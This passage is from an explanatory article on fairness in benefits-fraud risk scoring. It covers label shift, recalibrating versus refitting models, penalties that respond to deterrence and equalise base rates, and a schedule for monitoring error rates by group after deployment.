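Correcting the scores can create a conflict between flagging people by their risk and keeping error rates equal. If a wrongful investigation counts as 2 and a missed fraud as 3, the office should flag anyone whose risk is at least 40%. After the label shift, a member of group B with an old score of 0.5 has a 29% risk, so the office should flag only those with old scores of 0.7 or 0.9. Group B's TPR would then fall to 38.3% and its FPR to 5%, and the gap in TPR with group A would grow from 29 points to 45.7. A label shift alone leaves equal error rates equal, but a reasonable change of threshold in response may not. An office committed to equalised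 odds would have to keep the old threshold and investigate members of group B on weaker evidence.

Refitting a model takes far more data than recalibrating it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested updates to a score that identifies teenagers at risk. In all four survey years, the model refitted on 250 new records performed worse than the original, with an area under the ROC curve about 0.04 lower. The typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration did at least as well as refitting and often needed much less data.

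Simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* support the simplest correction when only the event rate changes. Without updating, a model still ranked patients equally well, but its average predictions drifted away from the actual event rate. When the event rate was constant, updating made calibration slightly worse, so an office shouldn't update just because an update is scheduled. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that simple recalibration is not enough when the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed. The features' effects then have to be re-estimated.

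### Base rates that respond to the rule

A fraud check may also change how many people commit fraud. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) explains why this effect can favour equal error rates. A single risk threshold counts a group's base rate against each member, though no member can change that rate by behaving well. A court deters crime better by responding only to evidence that depends on what the person did.

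*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* uses a similar model to ask when equal error rates and equal PPV can coexist. Each person compares the cost of complying with the benefit of a better chance at a favourable decision. Committing fraud raises a claimant's chance of a flag by TPR − FPR. If a flag costs the claimant an amount r, which the paper calls the stakes, a claimant stays honest when

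cost of honesty ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

In the paper's solution, the institution first equalises TPR and FPR, using lotteries where necessary, and then adjusts the stakes in each group until equal shares of both groups comply. The base rates are then equal, so PPV and FOR are too. The impossibility theorems still hold, but their condition of unequal base rates is no longer met.

Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that both groups have a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 12.1%, and that a flag costs a claimant £1,000. Honesty then saves a claimant an average of £429 in flag costs. Suppose also that the gain a claimant gives up by not committing fraud follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of £1,000 and an average of £0 in an advantaged group and £1,000 in a disadvantaged one. Then 67% of the advantaged group and 28% of the disadvantaged group stay honest. To raise the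 disadvantaged group's figure to 67%, the office would have to make a flag cost its members £3,333.

That penalty also falls on honest people. An honest claimant has a 12.1% chance of being flagged in either group, but the expected loss is £121 in the advantaged group and £405 in the other. The office has equalised the false positive rate but made each false positive more than three times as harmful in the other group. It could instead reward the claimants it clears, because only the difference between the two outcomes matters in the model. Some of those rewards would then go to fraudsters it had missed.

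Equalizing base rates requires different stakes for the two groups when one group has a larger share of members with costs above any given level. When the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can produce equal base rates. In one of the paper's examples, costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other but vary twice as much in the first, so 84% of each group has costs below 2. Stakes that make compliance worth 2 therefore equalize the base rates. No other equal stakes would achieve this, so the institution has to use these even if they are disproportionately harsh. If the distributions cross only below zero, the institution would have to reward people for not complying. In the paper's example of this, only 16% of each group complies.

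### How far the model applies

The model applies only if people make their choice after learning how the system will treat them. The paper limits its scope to ongoing choices, such as paying tax, following regulations and reporting income honestly, and excludes diagnoses and past crimes. It is unclear whether loan default fits, because some borrowers choose not to pay while others can't pay because they lost their jobs.

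Even in a benefits office, few claimants know the system's TPR and FPR, and many would learn of the check only when an investigator contacted them. People who do understand the system may change their paperwork rather than their conduct, which would alter fraudsters' scores and break the assumption that TPR and FPR are stable. The office would also need to know the costs of honesty in each group. If the disadvantaged group's average cost in the example were £1,200 instead of £1,000, only 59% of its members would stay honest at the £3,333 penalty, and PPV would be 76% in that group and 69% in the other.

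Setting penalties by race or sex would face the same legal objections as setting thresholds that way. The paper compares stakes that differ by group with fines scaled to income, which are more acceptable because they depend on each person's means. But such fines usually take less money from poorer people, whereas the disadvantaged group in the example pays more. The paper presents its mechanism as proof that the measures can coexist and does not recommend it for any particular use.

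If a check deters people, the office should consider TPR − FPR before it changes a threshold, even if it doesn't use the rest of the model. Raising group B's threshold after fraud fell would cut this difference from 43 points to 33, which would weaken the incentive that may have reduced fraud.

### A monitoring routine

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical imaging tasks, recommends estimating the new base rate first, then recalibrating, then resetting the decision rule, and finally measuring performance at the new base rate. For a benefits office that scores about 1,000 people from each group every month, a reasonable timetable would be:

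| When | What to recompute for each group |
|---|---|
| Every month | Number of people at each score, share flagged and estimated base rate |
| Every quarter, once investigations are complete | PPV and the share of fraudsters at each score above the threshold |
| Every six months, using random checks of unflagged people | Base rate, TPR, FPR, FOR and the gaps between groups, with margins of error |
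| Every year, and after any change to the model, the penalties or the eligibility rules | Costs of each error, choice of fairness measure and threshold |

Smaller organisations should wait until they have enough cases. With 1,000 claimants, the share flagged in group B has a margin of error of 2.7 points. Dividing by TPR − FPR increases this to 6.3 points for the estimated base rate, even if the old TPR and FPR are exactly right. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests and warns that fresh outcomes are scarce. Testing one rate in two groups every month at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm a year, so when the scores trigger an alarm, organisations should check outcomes before moving a threshold.

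The office can work out in advance which changes matter. With costs of 2 and 3, the best threshold changes when people with a score of 0.5 fall below a 40% risk, or people with a score of 0.3 rise above it. If the change is a label shift, that happens at these base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Stop flagging scores of 0.5 if it falls below | 40% | 22% |
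| Start flagging scores of 0.3 if it rises above | 61% | 40% |

A fall from 30% to 25% in group B would therefore require correcting the scores but not changing the threshold. The outcomes of people just above the threshold give a more direct test that does not assume label shift. If 25 of the 86 people in group B with a score of 0.5 turned out to be fraudsters, the Wilson interval would be 20% to 39%, which is just low enough to justify raising the threshold.

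The office should set separate limits for gaps between groups before it sees the new figures. If it has limited the gap in FPR to 10 points, for example, it should review the rule when the measured gap exceeds 10 points by more than its margin of error, even if the same threshold still has the lowest expected cost. If a gap is too uncertain to judge, the office should do more random checks. Each comparison should also give everyone the same length of time for the outcome to appear, or the office may repeat ProPublica's mistake and take a difference in follow-up for a change in behaviour.
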